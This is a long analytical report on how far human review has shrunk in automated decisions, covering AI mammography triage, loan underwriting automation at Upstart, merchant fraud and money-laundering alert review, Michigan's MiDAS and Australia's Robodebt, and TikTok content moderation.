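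Even the fair comparison, 24 against 54, combines two changes. A programme can help its radiologists with high-scoring scans and still have them read the low-scoring ones. If Córdoba's radiologists had also read the low-scoring scans and caught the same 11 cancers, the programme would have found 239 cancers instead of 228. This would have taken another 39,834 readings, or about 3,600 for each extra cancer.

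Figures from elsewhere show similar findings by radiologists in scans that software rates as low-risk. The Norwegian figures come from *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, which applied the software to past scans.

| Programme | Scans rated low-risk | Cancers radiologists found in them | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Córdoba (AITIC) | 19,917 | 11 | 1 in 1,800 |
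| Norway, scores 1 to 7 | 70,447 | 21 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Danish Capital Region | 53,438 | 14 | 1 in 3,800 |
| Germany (PRAIM) | 262,055 | 45 | 1 in 5,800 |

The programmes used different software, cut-offs and types of scan, and only one radiologist read each of the Danish scans, so the rates can't be used to rank the programmes. For comparison, PRAIM's radiologists found cancer in about one in 160 of all women screened. The risk in a low-scoring scan is therefore far below average, but not zero.

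In PRAIM, radiologists took a mean of 39 seconds to read a scan tagged normal. At that speed, two readers would together spend about 125 hours reading such scans for each cancer they found, not counting the 68 recalls.

### How many scans go unread in routine care

None of these percentages is the share of scans that go unread in ordinary practice. In the Danish programme, a radiologist reads every mammogram.

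Chest X-rays reached this stage earlier. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, according to Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application*. The company expected it to automate 15% to 40% of a hospital's or clinic's daily reporting, according to Fischer (2022) in *Oxipit scores CE Mark for first autonomous AI application, ChestLink*. At a clinic in Kaunas, ChestLink could potentially report 26% of all chest X-rays, or 40% of those from healthy patients, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Kaunas city polyclinic picks ChestLink to speed up preventative health checks*.

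Šeškinės Poliklinika, another Lithuanian clinic, handles over 2,700 chest X-rays a month, and Oxipit says its software autonomously reports "up to 80%" of the routine, healthy ones. This is the closest available evidence of actual use, but it is weak because the figure is a maximum, comes from the vendor and excludes abnormal scans. The Kaunas figures imply that about 65% of X-rays there were from healthy patients. If the share were the same at Šeškinės, the software would report at most about half of the clinic's chest X-rays without a radiologist, or roughly 1,400 a month.

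Certification came before much of the independent testing. According to AuntMinnie, researchers in Copenhagen who later tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients wrote that nobody had yet described how such models performed in a clinically well-characterised group. Norway was only starting its first pilot in June 2025 (Oxipit, 2025).

In September 2026, Vara received a European certificate for autonomous triage of screening mammograms, which it describes as the first in the world. Its earlier certificate, from October 2025, covers use of the software as an independent second reader, according to Vara (2025). PRAIM tested neither use, because two radiologists read every scan in that study and leaving some scans unread was only modeled.

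A European screening programme could buy Vara's product for autonomous triage, but AITIC, the prospective trial of that strategy, used a competitor's software, ScreenPoint's Transpara. ScreenPoint states that neither its European certificate nor its US clearance covers autonomous use. Vara itself says that programmes will not adopt autonomous triage "tomorrow", and a certificate doesn't override guidelines or sign-off rules that require a radiologist.

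### The case for reading less, and the objections

About 97% of screening mammograms are normal, according to Vara, and radiologists are scarce. Eisemann and colleagues expect the workload to grow as guidelines extend screening to women in their forties and early seventies. The more time radiologists spend confirming that healthy women are healthy, the less they have for suspicious scans and patients waiting for biopsies. Hospital budgets add to the pressure, but the shortage would be a problem even for a well-funded hospital.

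Skipping normal scans saves a smaller share of reading time than of scans, because normal scans are quicker to read. In PRAIM, readings averaged 39 seconds for scans tagged normal and 67 seconds for the others. At those speeds, leaving 56.7% of scans unread would save about 43% of reading time.

Small risks also add up in a national programme. Vara says that German sites using its software screen more than 250,000 women a month. If all those sites left scans tagged normal unread, and PRAIM's rates applied, about 1.7 million scans a year would go unread, including about 290 with cancers that radiologists would have found. The software might well catch more cancers than that through its alerts on other scans, but as in Córdoba, a programme could use the alerts and still have radiologists read the scans tagged normal. The strongest argument for autonomous triage is therefore that radiologists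 could spend the time better on other work, and neither trial measured what they would do with the time saved.

Software can also perform differently outside the setting where researchers tested it. Google's mammography software did well on 115,973 past scans from the UK's National Health Service. But *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran it on new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, the data had shifted enough that they needed to recalibrate its threshold. Such a shift is harder to notice with autonomous triage because no radiologist looks at the cleared scans. To address this, Vara uses a monitoring system that returns a site to full reading when its results move outside set limits.

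Updates cause a related problem, because a cut-off chosen for one version of the software won't necessarily clear the same scans in the next. In Norway, version 1.7 of Transpara gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. The newer version may well be better, but MASAI and AITIC both used version 1.7, while the Danish programme now uses 2.1.

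Radiologists also check the rest of the process. Elías-Cabot and colleagues warn that programmes will need automated image-quality checks and continuous software monitoring if radiologists stop reading a large share of scans, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*.

The loss of a second opinion matters most for cancers that are hard to see. In Córdoba, according to ScreenPoint, 91% of the cancers missed by the AI strategy had been spotted by only one of the two standard readers, which fits 10 of the 11 in the unread scans. The company takes this as a sign that the cancers were subtle. It also means that a single radiologist would, on average, have missed about five of the 11. The Danish count of 14 cancers in low-risk scans may likewise be too low, because only one radiologist read those scans. Vejborg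 lists data on interval cancers as the programme's next step, and those data should give a better idea of how many cancers it missed.

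## Lending: from loan officers to automatic approval

An underwriter decides whether a lender should make a loan, and on what terms. Much of the job is checking facts, such as the applicant's identity and income. The underwriter also judges how likely the applicant is to repay, and can make exceptions, such as for a nurse whose income fell last year because she was on parental leave.

Lenders mostly automated judging applicants before they automated checking documents. A credit history was easy to turn into a score because it is already a list of numbers with a known result, whereas payslips were on paper and somebody had to look at them.

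### Mortgages

The US company Fair, Isaac introduced its general-purpose credit score in 1989. The score condenses a person's borrowing record into one number that ranks applicants by their risk of falling behind on payments. In 1995, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from US lenders, released Desktop Underwriter and Loan Prospector, software that did more of the underwriter's work.

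The lender enters the application, and the software combines the applicant's credit record, income and debts with the deposit and the size of the loan. It returns a recommendation within minutes. If the recommendation is favourable, Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac will generally buy the loan, provided the information is correct. If the recommendation is unfavourable, the lender can refuse the loan or have an underwriter assess it by hand, under separate rules.

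Even after a favourable recommendation, the lender's staff still check the documents and sign off the loan, and some loans get another check after closing. The share of mortgages reviewed by people could therefore stay near 100% while underwriters lost most of their say in assessing repayment risk.

"Manual underwriting" is a narrower term than human review, and even manual underwriting is hard to count because US disclosure rules make public which automated system a lender used, but not what the system recommended. Human review can grow again if whoever sets the threshold for automated approval wants it to. In 2019, the Federal Housing Administration, which insures many loans to riskier borrowers, tightened its automated rules and expected to send another 40,000 to 50,000 loans a year to manual underwriting, or 4% to 5% of the loans it insured.

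Early evidence favoured automated underwriting. Gates, Perry and Zorn (2002), in *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending*, compared Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector software with underwriters who assessed the same loans by hand. The software approved more of the loans and predicted defaults more accurately. Freddie Mac employed the researchers and sold the software, so the test was not neutral.

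### Upstart's automated share

Upstart, a US company founded in 2012, runs software that banks and credit unions use to make consumer loans, mostly unsecured personal ones. Its published figures on automation go back to 2017.

| Period | Loans | Fully automated | Loans involving a person (approx.) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 70,457 | 34% | 46,500 |
| 2018 | 114,125 | 53% | 53,600 |
| 2019 | 215,122 | 66% | 73,100 |
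| January to September 2020 | 176,983 | 69% | 54,900 |
| 2021 | 1,314,591 | 69% | 407,500 |
| October to December 2023 | 129,664 | 89% | 14,300 |
| 2024 | 697,092 | 91% | 62,700 |
| January to June 2025 | 613,305 | 92% | 49,100 |
| January to June 2026 | 983,370 | 91% | 88,500 |

The figures up to 2020 come from Upstart's prospectus for its stock market listing, and the next figure is from its *2021 Annual Report*. The late 2023 share, from PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Automated Credit Origination Process Draws ‘Best Borrowers’*, covers unsecured loans only. The 2024 share is from deBanked's *Upstart* (2025), and the last two rows are from Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a quarterly report. Two other quarters fit the pattern, with shares of 88% in the third quarter of 2023 (Trivedi, 2023, *Upstart automates 88% of loan processes*) and 91% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Upstart.

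The biggest jump in automatic approval at Upstart came between 2021 and late 2023. The company handled 437,659 loans in 2023, a third of the 2021 total, so some of the rise may reflect a change in which borrowers were getting loans, as well as better software.

Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the automated share of Upstart's loans barely moved, but the number of loans involving a person rose from about 49,000 to as many as 88,500. The second figure is a maximum because Upstart includes withdrawals from a new credit line in its loan count but not in the automated share. Upstart also hired while automating in its early years. In the first nine months of 2020, it spent $6.4 million more on customer-operations staff than in the same period of 2019, which it attributed to a larger headcount.

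Most of the human work Upstart automated over this period was probably checking applicants' information rather than judging whether they would repay. Upstart's model already set each applicant's interest rate and maximum loan, according to a letter to the company from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator. Yet in 2017 a person was still involved in two out of three loans. Dave Girouard, then Upstart's chief executive, described the slow route as one where applicants upload documents, schedule phone calls and wait for a credit analyst, according to PYMNTS. These checks count as human review because the person doing them can stop a loan, but that person isn't necessarily assessing whether the applicant will repay.

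### What the 91% leaves out

Upstart currently measures automation as the share of loans, by number, "originated end-to-end with no human involvement required by the Company". In its prospectus, it used the simpler phrase "with no human involvement" and tracked every loan through to funding. It still tracks personal loans that far, but it now tracks car loans and home-equity credit lines only to approval, because some places require a person to act before the money goes out. As recently as the third quarter of 2025, Upstart tracked car loans until the agreement was signed.

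These changes make the series less comparable over time, but they matter less than the choice of denominator. They can't explain much of the rise, since personal loans made up most of the business.

Upstart counts only loans that it funded. In the fourth quarter of 2023, 92% of automatically approved applications became loans, but only 27% of those with a manual step did. Take 1,000 funded loans, of which 890 were automatic and 110 were not. At those rates, the automatic loans came from about 970 applications and the others from about 410. A person was therefore involved in around 30% of these applications, nearly three times the 11% that the published figure suggests. (This assumes that both sets of figures cover the same loans.)

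Girouard presented the gap between 92% and 27% as proof that good borrowers want a fast answer. The gap doesn't show how many borrowers the delay drove away, because the software sends doubtful cases to human reviewers, who refuse some of them. Some applicants surely also give up when asked for a bank statement.

Even the 30% figure excludes anyone the software turned down before a person got involved. In the second quarter of 2026, about one in five genuine rate inquiries led to a loan. The rest included both refusals and people who didn't want the offer. The published share would be the same whether Upstart's software made all of those refusals alone or a person read every refused applicant's file.

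The words "by the Company" also leave out the banks. Upstart's partners set their own eligibility rules, and the CFPB letter describes a model that assesses only applicants who meet them. A bank employee could examine a loan that Upstart counts as fully automated. Pape (2026), in *Who loses when Upstart becomes its own lender?*, reports that Upstart plans to open a national bank that would replace its partners as the main lender. The company's own involvement would then include the lender's, which may narrow this gap.

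### Do people or machines choose better loans?

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports an experiment in car lending that randomly assigned about 140,000 applications to human underwriters or to an algorithm. Random assignment matters because the comparison would be misleading if people got the harder cases. Loans that the algorithm underwrote earned 10.2% more profit, and their default rate was 6.8% lower.

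The algorithm's advantage was larger for complex loans, which conflicts with the common view that software should handle the easy cases and leave the hard ones to people. The researchers point to limits on how much information a person can weigh, and to conflicts between the underwriter's interests and the lender's. For example, an underwriter who deals with the same car dealers every week may find it hard to keep refusing their customers.

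*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) tested a smaller role for people. The lenders in the experiment already used a platform that generated credit models for business borrowers. A randomly chosen group also got a slider that let them adjust the model using their own judgement. That group's portfolios later performed better than the other lenders' portfolios.

The two results are compatible because the car-loan experiment replaced the person, while the slider experiment added one. The people in the two experiments may also have had different information. A supplier that sells to a shop on credit may hear that the shop has just lost its best customer, months before any database shows it. A car-loan underwriter mostly works from the same form the algorithm uses. If that explains the difference, human review is worth keeping in cases where the reviewer has information the software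 lacks, which are not necessarily the cases where the software is unsure.

### Where people still decide

Large business loans are the clearest case for keeping human reviewers. Suppose a bad decision on a loan to a manufacturer would cost the bank $2 million, and a $4,000 review would catch half of such mistakes. By the cost rule, the review is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 0.4%. On a $7,000 personal loan, the same review would cost more than it saved even if the loan were certain to fail, because catching half of such mistakes would save at most $3,500 per loan on average. A bank that makes 40 such business loans a year also has too few past cases to train a model, and the businesses differ widely.

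Credit scores can miss reliable borrowers with thin credit files, which contain few or no past loans. A recent immigrant may have paid her rent on time for years without leaving any record that a credit score uses. An underwriter can ask her for rent receipts and utility bills. This advantage over automated systems is shrinking, because software can identify rent payments in bank records as easily as a person can.

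Exceptions are harder to automate because the application form often doesn't ask for the relevant fact. If a nurse's income was low last year because she took parental leave, a model given only her tax return will treat her like someone whose hours were cut. A loan officer can take the leave into account, but can also use that discretion to favor friends or to turn down applicants out of prejudice.

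### Approval gaps between groups

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2022) provides the best mortgage evidence because it uses confidential data on the automated systems' recommendations. Black and Hispanic applicants were less likely than white applicants to get a favourable recommendation, although the software doesn't use race. They had lower credit scores on average, and larger debts relative to their home values or incomes. Such differences in measured risk explained most of the gap in refusal rates. Risk factors missing from the researchers' data explained at least part of the remaining 1 to 2 percentage points.

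So most of the disparity was already in the software's inputs before a loan officer made any decision. Automating the rest of the process would not change that part.

Automation can still help applicants whom loan officers treat unfairly. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) examines US pandemic loans to small businesses. Black-owned businesses got these loans mainly from automated online lenders, particularly in areas with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their processing, they lent more to Black-owned businesses. But the government carried the credit risk, so lenders didn't need to predict who would repay. The findings are therefore better evidence about automating paperwork than about automated credit scoring.

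Upstart's headline figure of 43% more approvals comes from comparing its current model with a hypothetical traditional one, not with human underwriters. In comments to a US standards agency, Hoopes, writing for the company, reported that under the tested model applicants under 25 were 32% more likely to be approved, and those earning less than $50,000 were 13% more likely. A model can approve more people in every group and still leave the gap between groups as wide as before.

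In December 2020, Upstart agreed to an outside audit after two advocacy groups raised concerns that its platform might unjustifiably disadvantage Black borrowers, according to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020). The auditor, the law firm Relman Colfax, later found significant gaps in approval between Black and white applicants. It also looked for a version of the model with smaller gaps, but the parties never agreed on whether that version lost too much accuracy to be workable.

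### Is 90% a floor?

The automated share of Upstart's loans has been between 91% and 92% since 2024. In its 2020 prospectus, when the share was 69%, the company already said it expected the figure to level off in the long term, but it rose to 88% within three years.

One possible reason for the current plateau is the changing mix of loans. Upstart has expanded quickly into car and home lending, where it automates less. If it automated 92% of personal loans and 20% of secured loans, and secured loans were 1% of the total, its overall share would be 91.3%. If those rates then rose to 94% and 40% while secured loans grew to 6% of the total, the overall share would fall to 90.8%. The published figure would round to 91% in both cases, even though both kinds of lending had become more automated.

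The limited figures by product fit this explanation. Automatic approval of home loans rose from under 1% in June 2025 to 10% in September and 20% in October, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves*. On Upstart's *Q4 and Full Year 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), Paul Gu, now its chief executive, said that language models had begun checking documents for car loans. The company had also launched its first voice models for verification calls. If a machine makes the call, the loan may no longer count as involving a person, even though the applicant still has to take the call.

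Document checks therefore seem unlikely to set a permanent minimum for human review. Legal requirements for a person to act before funding don't explain the 9% of loans that aren't fully automated either, because Upstart's definition of full automation for car and home loans covers only earlier steps.

Identity fraud could hold down the share of loans approved automatically for longer. When a thief borrows in someone else's name, the lender can lose the whole loan. On the average Upstart loan of about $7,000, a $30 check that catches 80% of thieves pays for itself whenever the chance of fraud is above about 0.5%. Better software can clear more of the honest applicants, but thieves adapt to it and can use AI to forge documents.

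Upstart also has a reason to care about this loss, because it may have to buy back a loan that turns out to involve identity theft. Investors and partner banks hold most of its loans and bear most of the ordinary defaults. Upstart's payments for buying back loans and compensating their holders rose from an immaterial amount in the second quarter of 2025 to $22.6 million a year later. The increase is a reason to watch fraud, but it doesn't prove that fraud has risen, because identity theft is only one of several possible causes and the company doesn't break the total down.

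Upstart's *2023 Annual Report* put the automated share of its small-dollar loans at 80% in the fourth quarter of that year, below the 89% for unsecured loans as a whole. Small loans were therefore checked more often, even though each one put less money at risk. Perhaps the software's predictions were less certain for those borrowers, or the product was newer.

On balance, the plateau looks more likely to be temporary than permanent. The share for personal loans alone would be a better test. If it has also been flat since 2024, the change in loan mix doesn't explain the plateau, and fraud is the more likely cause.

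## Fraud checks: who looks at a flagged payment or claim

An online shop has much less time than a lender to check a customer for fraud, because the customer expects an answer at the checkout, so software decides most orders within seconds. If an order looks doubtful, the shop can take the payment details and still have a person review the order before it sends the goods.

### One order, from checkout to queue

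Suppose a new customer orders a $600 camera for delivery to a hotel. The shop's software checks the card's security code and compares the billing address with the one the bank holds. It also checks whether the shop has seen the customer's device before and how many orders have come from it in the past hour. These checks are typical of the tools covered in CyberSource's *Online Fraud Benchmark Report* (2017), a survey of 466 US and Canadian businesses by a Visa-owned payments company.

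The camera order has the correct security code, but the delivery address is a hotel 800 miles from the billing address. Its score therefore falls between the shop's thresholds for automatic approval and refusal, and the order goes to the review queue.

An analyst checks whether the phone number belongs to the cardholder, searches for earlier orders under the same name or email address, and looks up the hotel. If doubts remain, the analyst can phone the customer, who may be a tourist. According to Visa's *Masters of Balance* (2019), a survey of nearly 2,800 fraud specialists, a review took 15 minutes on average, and 10 minutes at merchants that treated revenue, fraud losses and running costs all as top priorities. At those speeds, one analyst can review 32 to 48 orders in an eight-hour day.

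### False alarms and wrongly refused customers

If the tourist is honest, the flag was a false alarm that delayed the tourist and took up some of the shop's staff time. The harm is greater when the software or the analyst refuses a legitimate order, which the payments industry calls a false decline.

Mattei and Inhofe (2024), in *E-Commerce Fraud Landscape and Trends*, drew on interviews with 200 midsize and large merchants in the US and UK. They estimated that false declines cost merchants 1.51% of online sales on average, about six times the 0.25% they lost to fraud. The gap in profit is smaller because merchants still have the goods after declining an honest customer's payment.

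Shops, like lenders, can't see directly which of the customers they refused were honest. About a third of the merchants that track these false declines look for customers who try again and succeed, and many others count complaints. Both methods miss people who give up and buy elsewhere. A better test is to accept some suspicious orders on purpose and see whether the cardholder disputes the payment. Among merchants that track false declines, 16% in the US and 24% in the UK do this.

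Merchants also tend to underestimate their false decline rates. When Mattei and Inhofe asked merchants, 53% estimated their rate at below 1%, but the rate calculated from their data was that low for only 34%. The merchants in CyberSource's survey were even more optimistic. They refused 2.9% of domestic orders and believed that up to 10% of those refusals were mistakes, or at most 0.3% of domestic orders.

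Those merchants accepted 89% of the orders that people reviewed. That rate doesn't show that they were reviewing more than necessary, though CyberSource took it as a sign that they might be. If the other 11% were fraudulent, the queue's fraud rate was far above the 2.5% at which review paid for itself in the earlier example of the cost rule. The value of review also depends on what the software would have done without the analysts. If it would have refused the whole queue, the analysts saved most of those customers from a refusal.

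### What the merchant surveys show

The longest record of human review in online shopping comes from surveys by CyberSource, Visa and the Merchant Risk Council (MRC), a trade association for online merchants. In these surveys, merchants report what percentage of their orders they screen by hand.

| Year | Area | Average share screened by hand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | North America | 27% |
| 2015 | North America | 29% |
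| 2017 | US and Canada | 25% |
| 2019 | Global | About 25% |
| 2021 | Global | 20% |
| 2022 | Global | 18% |
| 2023 | Global | 19% |
| 2024 | Global, new format | 25% |
| 2025 | Global, new format | 23% |
| 2026 | Global, new format, sample rebalanced | 21% |

The first two figures come from the trade publication Digital Commerce 360, and PYMNTS's *Online Fraud's Biggest Problem* also gives the 29%. Their dates may be slightly off, because Visa's *CyberSource Brings Real-Time Fraud Analytics to Merchants* attributes the 27% to a 2015 report. The 2019 and 2021 figures are from Cybersource's *2021 Global Fraud Report*, and the next two are from Cybersource's *Global fraud and payments report 2022* and Visa (2023).

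The last row is from Visa Acceptance Solutions' *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), which describes a steady shift from manual to digital screening. Between 2024 and 2026, the manual share fell from 25% to 21%, while the share screened by software rose from 51% to 54%. But the manual share was 18% in 2022. Either merchants checked more orders by hand in 2024 and then cut back again, or the surveys measured different things.

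The second explanation is more likely. In 2019 and 2021, the survey asked merchants only for the percentage of orders they screened manually. The 2026 survey asked for the percentage of all orders they screened for fraud and reported manual and digital screening side by side. A merchant whose software scores every order and sends some to an analyst could reasonably answer the two versions differently.

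The method of averaging may have changed too. Visa Acceptance Solutions' *2025 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2025), the source of both the 2024 and 2025 figures, labels them "raw averages". The 2022 and 2023 reports used trimmed averages, which leave out extreme answers, for their main fraud statistics. If they also used trimmed averages for manual screening, switching to raw averages would have raised the figure, because a few small shops that check every order can raise a raw average considerably. Visa's *2024 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2024) can't confirm whether the method changed, because its section on fraud management gives no manual share.

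The older figures may also overstate human review. Each year from 2019 to 2023, between 19% and 25% of merchants either didn't review orders by hand or didn't know how many they reviewed. The charts show these merchants separately, so the averages may leave them out. If they do, and the missing fifth of merchants in 2023 reviewed nothing, that year's average would drop from 19% to about 15%.

The 2026 survey also included more merchants from Europe and Latin America and fewer from North America and Asia-Pacific, which probably explains only a small part of the latest fall. In the 2025 survey, merchants screened 25% of orders by hand in North America, 24% in Asia-Pacific, and 21% in both Europe and Latin America. Even moving a fifth of the sample from the first two regions to the other two would have lowered the average by only about 0.7 points, and it fell by two. The earlier fall, from 25%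 to 23%, happened before the sample changed.

The recent decline is probably real but small. North American merchants reported 27% in 2013 and 25% in 2025. The samples and questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign of a collapse in human review at the average merchant. Yet in each survey from 2021 to 2023, at least 60% of merchants planned to reduce or end manual review.

### The average merchant and the average order

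These averages count every merchant equally, however many orders it handles. Suppose one shop takes 1,000 orders and checks 47% of them, while another takes a million and checks 8%. The average across the two shops is 27.5%, but people see only about 8% of all the orders.

In CyberSource's 2017 survey, merchants with online sales below $5 million a year had people review 47% of orders, compared with 8% for merchants above $100 million. Digital Commerce 360 reports the same 8% for the largest merchants in 2015. A shift of orders towards large merchants would therefore lower the overall share that people review.

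The most specialised merchants review even less. In the 2025 survey, MRC members, most of them large, screened 3% of orders by hand and 86% digitally. Other large merchants screened 26% by hand. MRC members also reported lower fraud rates and fewer false declines, so reviewing so few orders by hand didn't obviously hurt them. But only 52 members answered the question, and they may already have had better data and more experienced staff. A merchant that reviewed as small a share without those advantages might do much worse.

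Visa's figure for human review in its own fraud tool, Decision Manager, is lower still. In a sales report, Visa (2023) put the share of transactions decided by automation at 98.4%, which leaves at most 1.6% for people. This doesn't contradict the survey averages, because they are averages across merchants and Visa's figure is a share of transactions. Visa also reports that fraud rates fall slightly when merchants eliminate manual review. This is weak evidence that review was useless, because merchants with little fraud or improving software are the most likely to drop it.

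People probably review about a fifth of orders at the average merchant, and a few percent or less at merchants with the most mature systems.

### Money-laundering alerts

A shop notices card fraud because it loses money. A bank has no such loss to alert it to money laundering, since the launderer is a paying customer. Most countries therefore require banks by law to look for suspicious activity and report it to the authorities.

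Monitoring software raises an alert when a customer's transactions match a pattern, such as repeated cash deposits just under $10,000, the amount above which US banks must report cash transactions. An analyst then compares the activity with what the bank knows about the customer. The analyst closes the alert if the deposits have an obvious explanation, such as a restaurant's nightly takings. Otherwise, as is probably the case for a student making the same deposits, the analyst sends it to an investigator, who decides whether the bank should file a report.

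Most alerts don't lead to a suspicious activity report. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large US banks, collected figures from 19 of them for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of the reports. These figures show how much human review goes into finding a small number of useful cases. They don't prove that the remaining alerts and reports were useless, because analysts miss things and police may use a report without contacting the bank.

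Banks can reduce this work by raising fewer alerts. HSBC reported in 2024 that a system it had developed with Google found two to four times as much suspicious activity as its previous one, with 60% fewer false alarms. If analysts still examined every alert under such a system, the share of alerts reviewed would stay at 100% while the share of customers reviewed fell.

Alternatively, software can close alerts after the bank has raised them. A model trained on analysts' past decisions scores each new alert, and the software closes those that strongly resemble earlier false alarms and records the reason. Some systems instead set an alert aside and reopen it if the customer's behaviour changes. Banks seldom publish how many alerts software closes without a person, so there is no series comparable to the one for merchants.

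Laundering that analysts missed can skew a model trained this way, much as missed errors skewed the online shop's estimates earlier. Random checks help less here, because even a careful reviewer may not recognise laundering from account records alone.

Counting alerts also leaves out everything the software never examined. According to the US Justice Department, TD Bank's American business left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, outside automated monitoring between January 2018 and April 2024. Its analysts could have read every alert without seeing any of those transactions. The bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties.

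### Michigan's MiDAS

Public agencies also use software to look for fraud, and their mistakes mainly harm the people they accuse. Before October 2013, staff at Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency investigated when a claimant's account didn't match an employer's records. They had to decide whether the claimant had lied or made an honest mistake, because only a deliberate falsehood is fraud.

The agency then introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which could take a case from the first mismatch to a finding of fraud. A federal appeals court described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). The software sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped using. Anyone who didn't reply within ten days or who gave certain answers could receive an automatic finding of fraud. The penalty was up to four times the overpayment,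 and the agency could take it from wages and tax refunds.

The software itself caused some mismatches because it could spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter, lost the job and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks, including the weeks without work.

The agency later re-examined its findings. MiDAS had made 40,195 findings of fraud without any human involvement, and 85% of them were wrong. Another 22,589 had some human involvement, and 44% of those were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings of fraud were false, although the number of people affected may be somewhat lower because one person could receive more than one finding.

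The difference between the 85% and 44% error rates suggests that human involvement helped, but people may have handled different kinds of cases, and some of their review may well have been nominal. An error rate of 44% is still far too high for accusing people of fraud.

In April 2015, claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in federal court. Later that year, the agency stopped making fully automated findings of fraud and gave the decision back to staff. In a settlement in early 2017, it agreed to review the earlier findings, and it refunded about $21 million. By then, some of the people it had accused had gone bankrupt.

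### Australia's Robodebt

Australia automated a similar check on a larger scale. Its welfare agency compared the income people had reported every fortnight with the annual income in their tax records. A mismatch could mean the agency had overpaid someone, but it could also mean the person had worked for only part of the year. Compliance officers used to investigate about 20,000 of these cases a year and could ask employers for payslips showing when the person had earned the money.

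From 2015, a scheme that became known as Robodebt moved that work to the recipients. The agency sent automated letters asking them to explain the mismatch, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. If they didn't respond or couldn't produce the records, the system divided their annual income evenly across the year and calculated a debt. At its height in 2016, the scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week, as many as officers had previously handled in a year.

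Suppose someone earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost the job and claimed benefits from January to June. Averaging spreads that income over the year's 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. The person correctly reported earning nothing in the 13 fortnights on benefits, but the system would treat all 13 reports as false.

When Justice Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia approved a class action settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people may have owed something, but averaging couldn't show who did or how much.

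In 2017, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government didn't appeal, but it continued the scheme. It stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a Federal Court case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato. In May 2020 it promised refunds. A royal commission later described the scheme as "neither fair nor legal". Australia abandoned its method of calculating debts, whereas Michigan had kept its process and put staff back in charge of it.

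### Why a shop notices sooner

A shop that refuses an honest customer loses a sale, and one that accepts a stolen card usually loses the goods. A refused customer may try again within minutes or complain the same day, and the shop can release the order or change its rule within days. A shop that suddenly refused 85% of its honest customers would see its sales collapse by the end of the day. Stolen cards take longer to detect, because the cardholder has to notice the payment and dispute it. Visa warns that collecting enough disputes to judge a rule change can take months.

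False accusations brought in money for the agencies in Michigan and Australia. In an agency's accounts, each one looked like an overpayment that the software had caught, and a claimant who was too frightened or confused to reply looked much like a guilty one. Claimants also couldn't switch to another provider, as a shop's customers can. The agencies learned of their errors mainly through appeals and complaints, which they could ignore for much longer than a shop can ignore lost sales. Michigan's MiDAS made automatic findings for about two years before it was stopped from doing so, and Australia's Robodebt ran for more than four.

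Banks are somewhere in between. Every false alarm takes up analysts' time, so banks always have a reason to close more alerts, while the penalty for missing a money launderer may come years later or never.

Better feedback would have cost the agencies little. Michigan could have asked experienced staff to re-examine 100 randomly chosen fraud findings in the first month. If the error rate was already near 85%, they would have found about 85 mistakes.

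## Content moderation: which posts a person still checks

Social platforms have never had people check most posts. Between April and June 2024, TikTok removed 178.8 million videos, about 1% of uploads, according to Daily Mirror's *TikTok releases 2Q 2024 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* (2024). That implies roughly 18 billion uploads. At 30 seconds each, watching them all would take more than 300,000 full-time reviewers. The decline in human review has therefore taken place among the small minority of posts that software or users flag.

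### The route of a post

If a history teacher uploads a video to TikTok of herself reading out a racist poster from the 1930s, software checks it before other users can see it. According to TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), separate tools check the picture for forbidden objects, analyze the audio and text, and compare the video with material the company has removed before.

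A classifier estimates how likely a post is to break a given rule. To use invented numbers, a platform might automatically remove posts that its hate-speech classifier scores above 0.95 and send those between 0.5 and 0.95 to a person. If the teacher's video scores 0.7, it joins the review queue, where a moderator can see that it is a lesson and let it go up. A video praising the poster might score 0.97 and be removed, and an insult in new slang might score 0.1 and go up, both without anyone checking.

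TikTok removes posts automatically when it considers the violation clear-cut, and gives nudity as an example. Software can identify known images of child abuse without scoring them, by matching their digital fingerprints against shared lists.

A person can still check a post after it goes up if a user reports it, if it becomes popular, or if TikTok takes it down and its author appeals. But TikTok uses software to settle reports of obvious violations, and leaves new or complex ones to people. In its first report under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), TikTok (2023) wrote that it manually reviewed videos once they reached certain numbers of views. In its later California report, it says only that its systems "may send" such videos to moderators. The two reports cover different places, so the practice may not have changed.

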